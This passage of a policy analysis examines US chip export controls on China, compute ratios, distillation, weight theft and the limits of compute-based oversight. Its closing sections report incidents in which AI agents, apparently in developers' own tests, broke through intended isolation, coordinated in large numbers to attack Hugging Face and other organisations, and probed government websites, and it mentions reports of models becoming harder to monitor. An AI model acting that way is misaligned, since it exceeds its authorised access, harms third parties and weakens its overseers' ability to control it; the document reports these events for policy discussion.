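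The rule had been in force for only a week, so it does not explain why Z.AI was already late. One of Reuters' unnamed sources attributed that delay partly to American companies' measures against distillation, and said the rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot's estimate is also a forecast. It assumes a complete loss of overseas access, but BIS will consider licences case by case.

The actions of suppliers and customers are stronger evidence. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list, according to Reuters, citing the Financial Times. Moonshot reportedly gave up a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Bankers are reconsidering a loan to Aolani Cloud, a Singaporean company that planned to buy Nvidia chips and rent them to ByteDance. Chinese companies may still get some of this compute elsewhere.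 Moonshot is now trying to rent more in Europe.

Chinese developers were short of compute before the rule. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because of the shortage. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions soon after releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it could not serve everyone who wanted the model.

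### Enforcement, and chips that report their location

Chip controls also depend on whether officials act on the evidence they have. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to reporting that Epoch AI cites, it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia's own inventory accounted for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips may not all have gone to China.

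Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. The department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, according to *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group. If Trump's explanation is right, the government had the power to act but held back for the sake of diplomacy, whereas the argument for controlling compute assumes that a democracy will use such powers to reduce risk.

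Enforcement can work when a country that chips are smuggled through helps. Malaysia began requiring permits for AI chip exports after the United States threatened to restrict Malaysia's own supply. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80 percent, according to 80,000 Hours, although some smugglers may have found other routes.

Several members of Congress want the Commerce Department to track chips after export. Senior House Republicans asked to include the Chip Security Act and three other bills in the annual defence legislation, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*. One way to track chips is the built-in location check that Hendrycks and colleagues favour. In one version, a server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels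 faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a server in Singapore gets the answer within four thousandths of a second of sending the number, the chip must be within 600 kilometres, so it can't be in mainland China. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make it seem closer.

Such a check would have shown much sooner whether Megaspeed's missing chips were still in Southeast Asia. It would also defeat smugglers' trick of replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. But someone who extracts the secret key could answer on the chip's behalf, and an owner could disconnect the chip. Officials would have to treat a missing response as a reason to visit or to stop further sales. The check also wouldn't cover chips already sold without it, or prevent someone in Beijing from remotely using a chip in Malaysia.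 By ChinaTalk's estimates, smuggled chips make up only about a sixth of China's compute, so even perfect location checks would not affect most of it.

### How large is the compute lead?

Rhodium Group compared two policies. Under a "transactional" policy, the United States lets Chinese companies rent compute from the big American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, the United States blocks remote access and smuggling and stops licensing H200s. The table shows the ratio of the compute the United States would have to the compute Chinese firms could use, including what they rent.

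| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium Group estimates that, without strict enforcement, the 2027 gap in the second scenario would be sixfold. It thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled mix of the two policies.

Other published ratios of American to Chinese compute range from about 5 to more than 100, mostly because they count different things. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that China has about 15 percent of the world's compute and that countries other than the United States and China have 10 percent, which leaves the United States with five times as much as China. 80,000 Hours puts the ratio at 16, which is close to what a count by owner would suggest, since the five American hyperscalers alone own about 13 times as much compute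 as all Chinese companies.

How rented chips are counted makes a particularly large difference to these estimates. ChinaTalk estimates that the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and that Chinese companies can use 2.8 million of them, including rented chips, so everyone else has about 6 times as much. If rented chips count towards the countries that host them, China has only 1.8 million and the ratio rises to 10. An estimate of 10 or 11 times can describe much the same chips as an estimate of 6. Estimates of the rented share also vary widely. King (2026) argues in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that even a modest share of American cloud compute could raise China's total by more than 60 percent.

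The largest ratios compare new production. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make about 25 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026. Feith, in an analysis on the Hudson Institute's website, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that puts American production at 43 to 111 times Huawei's. These figures leave out the American chips that Chinese companies already use, so they are a poor guide to what Chinese developers can train today. The ratios of 5 to 7 are a better guide to that. The production ratios do indicate how wide the gap could become if the United States closed every other route and the American chips in Chinese hands wore out.

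### Do controls speed up China's chip industry?

Nvidia argues that China should stay dependent on American chips, a policy that would also earn Nvidia the most money. Some people without that financial interest agree. A Hindustan Times column describes offshore renting as a deliberate trade-off in which Chinese developers spent money on American chips instead of Chinese ones, and the United States had a chance to see what they were doing. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the controls have cost American and allied chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars, some of which they would have spent on research.

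Chinese developers show signs of switching to Chinese chips. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources, and Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about training. Chinese companies already made 41 percent of the AI-server chips shipped in China in 2025, according to *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing from the data vendor WireScreen. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, plans to double its capacity for one of its most advanced processes in 2026.

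But Chinese factories can't yet replace what the controls block. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia makes the equivalent of 23 million. The main shortage is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips will use Chinese-made HBM, while the others rely on stockpiled or smuggled HBM, or on slower memory. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output might stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied that year, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

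The controls on chipmaking machines also hold back China's processors. Without ASML's best equipment, SMIC fits about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC does, and Epoch AI expects that gap to last through 2030. Huawei can partly compensate by linking more chips together, but each extra chip needs memory that Huawei does not have.

These figures show that Chinese production is small, but not how much smaller it would have been without controls. Supporters of controls reply that Beijing had already decided to become self-reliant. Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy H20s and H200s when Washington allowed it supports this view, since a government content to depend on American chips would have let companies buy them. Selling China more chips might therefore have done little to slow Huawei.

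By Rhodium Group's numbers, the benefit of strict enforcement depends heavily on whether it speeds up Chinese chipmaking. If Chinese chipmaking would grow at the same rate with or without strict enforcement, then strict enforcement leaves a wider gap in 2030, of 17 times instead of 5 if growth is slow, or 5 times instead of 3 if it is fast. If strict enforcement turns slow growth into fast growth, the gap in 2030 is 5 times either way, and the United States gains only a few years of a wider lead. Epoch AI's forecasts make fast growth look unlikely before 2030.

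Triolo told VOA that 2027 will be a critical year for finding out whether Huawei's systems can stay reliable through a long training run. DeepSeek's V5 will be an early test. If it performs well, Chinese developers will have more reason to buy Huawei chips, though Huawei would still need the memory to make enough of them.

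## How much of a compute lead becomes a capability lead?

The United States has between 5 and 16 times as much compute as China, depending mainly on which country rented chips are counted toward, but its best models are only about seven months ahead of China's. Defenders need time, and extra chips give them more of it only if rivals take longer to match American models as a result.

### What extra compute buys

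More compute lets a developer train a larger model on more data. In 2022, researchers at the AI company DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and measured how badly each one predicted text. Their paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to the results:

error = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and A, B and E are constants. E is the error that no amount of training removes, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the rest of the error by about 30 percent if the developer divides the compute sensibly between a larger model and more text. Going from 1,000 chips to 10,000 therefore cuts that error by about the same proportion as going from 10,000 to 100,000.

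Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and learns from its successful attempts. American firms use more than half their compute for such methods, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

Developers also need compute for experiments. They have to try many ideas to find the few that work, and some ideas look good in a small model but fail in a large one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as those two companies combined.

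Finally, a developer with more compute can run more copies of a finished model and let each copy work longer on a hard problem. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones during 2025, but argued that the United States would still benefit from its larger total compute. The prediction was wrong, but the argument is still important. If two countries have equally good models but one can run ten times as many copies, that country can do far more with them.

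### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI combines the results of many standard tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, every leading model since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 months.

Epoch AI calculated how far the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, lagged behind the world's best models on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the last date when the world's best model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model must score higher than the model it is catching up with.

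For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. But the uncertainty range for Kimi's score runs from 148 to 159, so Kimi might count as level with Gemini 3 Pro or even a later model under the looser test.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. American companies also don't release some of their best models, so the index cannot include them.

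Other measurements give similar results. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, compared the length of the tasks that models can complete and found a gap of 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks, in a study reported by NDTV.

A developer can be half a year behind even if its models score only slightly lower on tests. Stanford University's AI Index puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7 percent, as The Next Web (2026) reports, but that percentage depends on how the tests are scored and does not show how long a developer would take to close the gap.

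The size of a capability lead also depends on when it is measured. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes a cycle in which one company pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out how it did so and close the gap. SemiAnalysis found that the time open models took to catch up halved with each generation.

The gap may now be widening again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap could reach nine months because of American measures against chip rentals and distillation. The best American model scores 65 on an index by the company Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model scores 47. But part of that difference comes from changes Artificial Analysis made to its tests in recent weeks.

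All these measurements are backward-looking. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. The two are equal only if both sides keep improving at the same steady rate. If a developer has just lost its chips, the backward-looking gap will understate how long it needs to catch up.

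### From chips to months

A simple formula gives the lag one would expect from compute alone. It uses "effective compute", which is the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower, both use the same algorithms, and the effective compute of each grows g times a year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after t years, when its effective compute has grown R times. That means gᵗ = R, so:

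lag in years = ln(R) / ln(g)

Suppose R is 16, the compute used to train leading models grows fivefold a year, and better algorithms make that compute three times as effective each year. Then g is 5 × 3 = 15, and the lag is ln 16 / ln 15 years, or about 12 months. If distillation helps the follower as much as having four times as many chips, the effective ratio falls from 16 to 4, and the lag falls to about 6 months.

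These results are close to figures from 80,000 Hours, which says that Chinese models are 6.5 months behind and that compute alone would put them 13 months behind. It attributes the 13-month figure only to "researchers". The 6.5-month figure, which it says comes from dozens of AI tests, is close to Epoch AI's average.

80,000 Hours attributes the difference to distillation. It cites an Institute for Progress estimate that distillation closes about half the gap, and says this is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The second figure follows from the first, because halving the lag in the formula means taking the square root of the ratio, which reduces it from 16 to 4.

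Explanations other than distillation are also possible. The table shows how the lag changes with the compute ratio and the rate of algorithmic progress, assuming compute still grows fivefold a year.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Lag if the ratio is 16 | Lag if the ratio is 6 | Lag if the ratio is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 12 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 20 times | 7 months | 5 months | 4 months |
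| 60 times | 6 months | 4 months | 3 months |

A compute ratio of 6, roughly what ChinaTalk's count gives when it includes rented chips, produces a lag of 8 months without distillation. So does a ratio of 16 with somewhat faster algorithmic progress. Since distillation is only one of three explanations that fit the observed lag, we can't infer from the lag how much distillation shortens it.

Researchers disagree about how fast algorithms improve for a developer that is catching up. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, gives the highest estimate. A contributor to the discussion read the data as showing that the cost of reaching a given test score falls by a factor of 16 to 26 each year, but thought this overstated algorithmic progress and that a factor of 3 was too low. Such estimates already include some of the benefit of distillation, so adding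 distillation to a high rate of progress would count that benefit twice.

The formula also treats each country as a single developer, but both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. This is part of why AI Futures Project expects a fivefold compute advantage to give a lead of only three to six months. How good each country's best model is depends on how much compute its best-equipped developer can use. If Beijing gave most of China's chips to one company, China's lag could shrink without any additional chips.

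With g at 15, doubling the compute ratio adds only about three months to the lag. Rhodium Group expects strict enforcement to double the ratio in 2027, from 6 to 12, which would lengthen the lag from about 8 months to 11. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would require a ratio of 15 for 12 months and 225 for 24. The lead can reach 24 months only if something else also changes, such as Chinese developers losing access to American methods as well as chips.

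Slower growth in effective compute would also lengthen the lag. The follower would need longer to match the leader's current models, even though the leader's models would be no better relative to the follower's. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates ten times the compute with a lead of one to two years, which is right if effective compute grows by a factor of 3 to 10 each year.

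### Distillation

Training a model on a stronger model's answers saves compute because the stronger model's developer has already done the trial and error. A model learning by reinforcement may fail at a problem many times before it succeeds, but one trained on the stronger model's answers can copy a successful solution straight away.

Distillation, which trains one model on examples from another, reduces the need for compute without removing it. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. Larger models can learn more this way. In Epoch AI's comparison of versions of DeepSeek's R1 model on a mathematics competition, the original scored 79.8 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent.

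Chinese developers have distilled American models on a very large scale. Helen Toner (2026), a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that, according to a report by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic later said that Alibaba alone had exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, according to 80,000 Hours. All these numbers come from Anthropic, which would profit from rules against distillation. But an independent Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

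It is harder to say how much distillation helps. Epoch AI thinks it can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold, and stresses that the evidence is weak. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without it. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) accepts that synthetic data from leading models helps greatly in starting to train a reasoning model, but denies that it drives most Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says distillation can help a developer catch up much faster, but calls the effect of the campaigns Anthropic described "very mixed", because developers use much of the output just to clean up existing data.

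American companies made distillation harder in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI moved to close a loophole, discovered in August, that let Chinese firms see the American models' step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic also began charging for suspicious requests that Claude refuses. The company says its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but may cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue and may not stay effective.

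Losing data may not reduce a model's ability by as much. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have got 100 billion tokens (pieces of words) from Claude, whereas about 4 billion were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1. MiniMax could lose 96 percent of its tokens and still have that many. Distillers can also no longer see the model's working, which might matter more because other models learn to reason from it.

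ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not distil other companies' models, and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* explains that Zhang thought distillation could help a company keep closing the gap but would make it hard to overtake the leader. The Information reported that the decision was also meant to avoid angering the White House. If Zhang is right, American measures against distillation could make Chinese developers weaker for a few years and more original later.

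Governments cannot simply ban distillation. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, notes that developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and that OpenAI sells tools for it. The Institute for Law & AI distinguishes this ordinary use from mass extraction through fraudulent accounts. A rule against using fraudulent accounts would still allow ordinary distillation, but companies would have to detect them.

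### Published and stolen weights

Most leading American developers keep the weights of their best models secret, but many Chinese developers publish theirs. Once one of these Chinese developers catches up, everyone else who can run its model does too. If chip controls on China delay such a model by three months, they also delay the day when a terrorist group can download it.

Running the best open-weight models still takes expensive hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Mozilla found that the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top one, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. A group with one chip is therefore much more than four months behind, unless it rents more chips.

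Chinese companies may also publish fewer of their best models in future. Anthropic reports that they seem to be keeping more of them private, and Epoch AI sees signs of this at Alibaba. Keeping models private would close one route by which dangerous abilities reach small groups, but it would not make the Chinese state's own models worse.

Theft could eliminate a lead overnight, since a file the size of Kimi K3 fits on an ordinary hard drive. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report, Nevo and colleagues set out five levels of security according to the attackers that each should stop:

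1. amateurs
2. professional hackers who look for easy targets
3. criminal syndicates and insiders
4. routine operations by the leading cyber powers
5. the highest-priority operations of the most capable states

"Securing AI Model Weights" lists 38 ways to steal weights, from hacking a server to bribing an employee, and estimates that stopping the most capable states would take years of further investment. The top two of its five security levels matter most for a compute lead over China. A company that reaches only the third might stop criminals from stealing its model but fail to stop a state. A shortage of chips would then limit only how widely that state could run the model and how soon it could build a better one.

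### Shared research and better efficiency

Ideas also spread without theft, because researchers read each other's papers, change jobs and gossip. Just knowing that something works helps others, because they can then concentrate on it. Epoch AI notes that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies released their own within months, some using several times less compute.

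This exchange helps both sides. American developers can read Chinese papers, and open-weight models are especially easy to learn from. The newsletter AI Under Heaven says Chinese developers lead the world in research on efficient models. But if both sides adopt a method that halves the compute needed for training, an American developer with ten times a Chinese developer's compute still has ten times the effective compute. The follower also needs months for a new training run, and the leader makes further progress in that time.

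*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) describes two effects of more efficient training. The access effect is that more developers can afford to train a model with a given ability. The performance effect is that each developer can build a better model with the compute it already has. The largest developers therefore tend to discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and smaller developers get them later.

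Epoch AI's data on individual models illustrates the access effect. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scored higher on the index than GPT-4 with less than a sixth of the training compute. By then, OpenAI had moved on to o1 and o3. DeepSeek's impressive efficiency gains are therefore consistent with compute still determining who was in front.

The performance effect gives the leader less of an advantage if extra ability stops being useful. Once a model is good enough to help someone carry out a particular attack, they may not need a better one. The lead then helps only if defenders use the better model, or the time before others catch up, to make the attack harder.

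### The adaptation buffer

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time between when an ability first appears in a leading model and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". Defenders could use this time to repair software, for example, or to start screening orders for synthetic DNA. Like Sastry and colleagues, Toner expects controls to delay the spread of an ability more than prevent it.

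The buffer lasts only until an ability spreads by the fastest available route. Suppose a group is limited to a hundredth of the compute the first developer used. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the group could train an equally good model after ln(100) / ln(3), or about 4.2 years. If they become twenty times as efficient each year, it could do so after about a year and a half. But if someone publishes an equally good model six months after the first one appears, the group can use that model, and the buffer lasts only six months. Theft could make it shorter still.

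Controlling compute therefore helps defenders most when they know the buffer has begun. They can use more of the buffer if companies share new models with them before release.

### Would self-improving AI make a lead permanent?

AI systems already help to build their successors by writing code and running experiments. Rhodium Group describes a spectrum of such automation, ending with models that build better models without human intervention. That is not yet possible but may be close. If it happens, reaching that point first may be the main reason to want a compute lead.

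Anthropic expects compute to matter more as models do more of the research. A company with more chips can run more AI researchers and test more of their ideas. This leads to better algorithms, which let the company get better results from the same chips. Chinese companies could copy the finished models but might lack the systems needed to keep up. Hindustan Times reports that researchers at Chinese laboratories share this concern.

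Suppose the leader starts with 16 times the follower's compute, and AI researchers raise the leader's yearly algorithmic gain from 3-fold to 10-fold while the follower's stays at 3-fold. After a year, the leader's advantage in effective compute would have grown from 16-fold to 53-fold. By the lag formula, the follower would then need almost 18 months to reach the leader's latest model, and longer with each year that the difference in algorithmic gains lasted. The usual backward-looking measurement would still show a gap of about 12 months because the leader's progress sped up so recently, so people who relied on that measurement would notice the change late.

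Others think self-improvement will be gradual. Rhodium Group names Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, as a prominent example, but Nvidia wanted to sell more chips to China. Other reasons for doubt do not depend on Nvidia's interests. AI systems that do research still need compute to test their ideas, so progress may slow once they have more ideas than chips. Their discoveries may also leak, like those of human researchers. Chinese developers also use AI in their research and say it is speeding up their work, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

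If both sides gained equally, the lead in months would shrink. For example, if everyone's algorithms improved tenfold a year, a compute ratio of 16 would give a lead of about eight and a half months instead of 12. A lead becomes permanent only if the leader keeps improving faster and the follower cannot obtain its methods or models. Secrecy and security would then matter as much as chips, because a follower that stole the leading model could use it to do its own AI research.

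## Does hosting compute let a government oversee its use?

The United States hosts about three-quarters of the world's AI compute, but no federal AI law requires developers to tell the government what they run on it. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the company running the agents did not know until then, officials could hardly have known sooner just because the chips were in the United States.

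A government that hosts a data centre can inspect it or, with the right laws, order the operator to stop. But officials need to know when to use that power, and most of the information they need belongs to private companies.

### Who knows what runs in a data centre?

The electricity company knows how much power the site draws. The cloud company knows who rents the chips and for how long, and can often tell from the pattern of activity whether a customer is training a model or running one. Only the developer knows which model it is and how it did in tests. The developer's logs record what the model's agents have done, but they can be so long that nobody reads most of them. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said in November that AI companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e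 Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

A government can also have legal power without hosting much compute. The European Union, for example, can demand documents from any developer that offers a general-purpose model to Europeans. It can do this because developers want European customers, so the location of the chips doesn't matter.

### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate the size of a training run before anyone has tested the model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers whose training runs exceed 10²⁶ operations to publish their safety plans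 and report critical incidents to the state.

An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed does about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. To reach the European threshold in that time, a developer needs about 3,300 H100s, and to reach the Californian one, about 33,000. Google owns the equivalent of about five million H100s, so a run at the Californian threshold would use less than 1 percent of its capacity. An inspector who knew exactly how many chips Google had would not notice the run. In practice, officials learn that a model has crossed a threshold when its developer tells them.

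Thresholds also miss small models that have become dangerous. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in about two years, and a developer could then train its equal without reaching either limit. If they become twenty times as efficient each year, this will take nine months. Distillation can shorten the time further.

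Both thresholds are based on training compute, so a developer doesn't cross another threshold by running a million copies of a model instead of ten. They also rarely apply to people who alter open-weight models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who alters a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the changes use more than a third of the compute used to train the original, which is far more than it takes to remove a model's safeguards.

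Some of these gaps are deliberate. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of such rules because monitoring it would intrude on many people's privacy. A threshold works reasonably well for deciding which few companies officials should question first, but it doesn't show which models are safe.

### Customer checks and reports of training runs

The American remote-access rule of November 2026 requires chip suppliers to carry out the strictest customer checks now in force. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers may have to look beyond a data centre's direct customers, because a Chinese or other restricted company can rent through an intermediary. The rule also applies when someone trains a model on the rented chips and then provides it to a restricted company, according to Jones Day's *United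 States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A data centre that starts serving restricted companies years after buying its chips needs a licence at that point.

These checks reveal who owns the customer and how much compute it gets, but little about what it does with that compute. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing export restrictions. An American company could rent 100,000 chips in Malaysia for a reckless experiment and still pass the checks. The rule covers only data centres abroad, so the US government now demands more information about who rents chips in Malaysia than about who rents them in Virginia.

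Governments could instead require both developers and cloud companies to report large training runs, as Sastry and colleagues suggest. Officials could then compare the reports, so a developer that wanted to hide a run would need its cloud company to hide it too. In 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The November 2026 rule also removed an export category that Biden had created for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS had already said it would not enforce the rule that created the category.

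### Checking workloads on the chip

Some researchers want chips to record evidence of what they run. In a design that Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, each chip would occasionally save a short fingerprint of the weights it was training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the whole training run, including the data and code. Inspectors would rerun a few randomly chosen parts of the training and check that the results matched the fingerprints. A developer that had secretly trained a different model could not produce a matching record.

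This method would reveal hidden training much better than counting chips. But the chips would need hardware that owners could not tamper with, and inspectors would see some of a company's most valuable secrets. Sastry and colleagues list such leaks among the main risks of monitoring compute. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt frontier AI worldwide. Their plan in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) depends on monitoring, yet they still list how to monitor known compute as an open research question. No government requires workload checks on chips today. The location checks that Congress is considering would show where a chip is, but not what it is running.

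The table shows what each tool would tell officials in four cases.

| Tool | Frontier training run | Small model | Heavy inference | Altered open-weight model | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Yes, if the developer reports it | No | No | Only after a lot of further training | Yes, in the EU and California |
| Customer checks | Who the customer is | Only if the customer rents a lot of compute | Who the customer is | Only if the customer rents a lot of compute | Yes, for Chinese and other restricted customers abroad |
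| Training reports from cloud companies | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Workload checks on the chip | Yes, if the hardware is secure | Possibly, on chips that have the feature | That it is happening, but not what the model does | Possibly, on chips that have the feature | No |

### What developers must do now

The EU has had the strongest powers in force since 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate a model before release, restrict access to it, and fine its developer up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

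The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered security, testing by outside experts, and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If a developer's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model.

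Until the EU can verify developers' claims, it depends heavily on what they choose to tell it. Several civil society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, complained in an open letter that the EU AI Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use and test results. That would be easier if more of the data centres were in Europe, because inspectors would not need another government's help to enter them.

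In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. Illinois passed an audit law, SB 315, in 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In June 2026, President Trump set up a voluntary system for the federal government to examine frontier models before release. On 29 September, he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

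The signatories promised to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor will check both, and an independent committee of each company's board will read the audits and make sure managers fix any problems. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal means of enforcement.

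The companies met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies will set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have the board committees meet by then. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Accord, but Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which host much of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, did not. The Accord therefore concerns developers' promises about their models much more than control of data centres.

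Amodei's plan for compulsory testing above a compute threshold would go much further than the Accord. A federal agency or government-authorised private organisations could run the tests, and the government could block or reverse a release. Developers would have to report safety incidents promptly and get experts to try to break into their systems. He would limit the blocking power to four kinds of risk and add protections against political favouritism.

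His company could gain from such a system, since large developers can afford testing more easily than small ones. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. A high threshold would reduce this problem by exempting small developers, but it would also exempt small models that turned out to be dangerous.

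Power to block a release also does not cover models that a company runs internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of one of OpenAI's own tests. Amodei's reporting duty would be more useful in such a case, if the developer noticed what had happened.

### The agent incidents

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, investigated it and published its findings in August. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

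On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. AI agents from American companies also reached an Australian government portal without permission, and OpenAI said in September that its agents had probed American government websites during the summer.

The AI Act requires developers to report such incidents to the EU immediately, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had sent reports, but said the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. On 6 November, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically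 harder to monitor.

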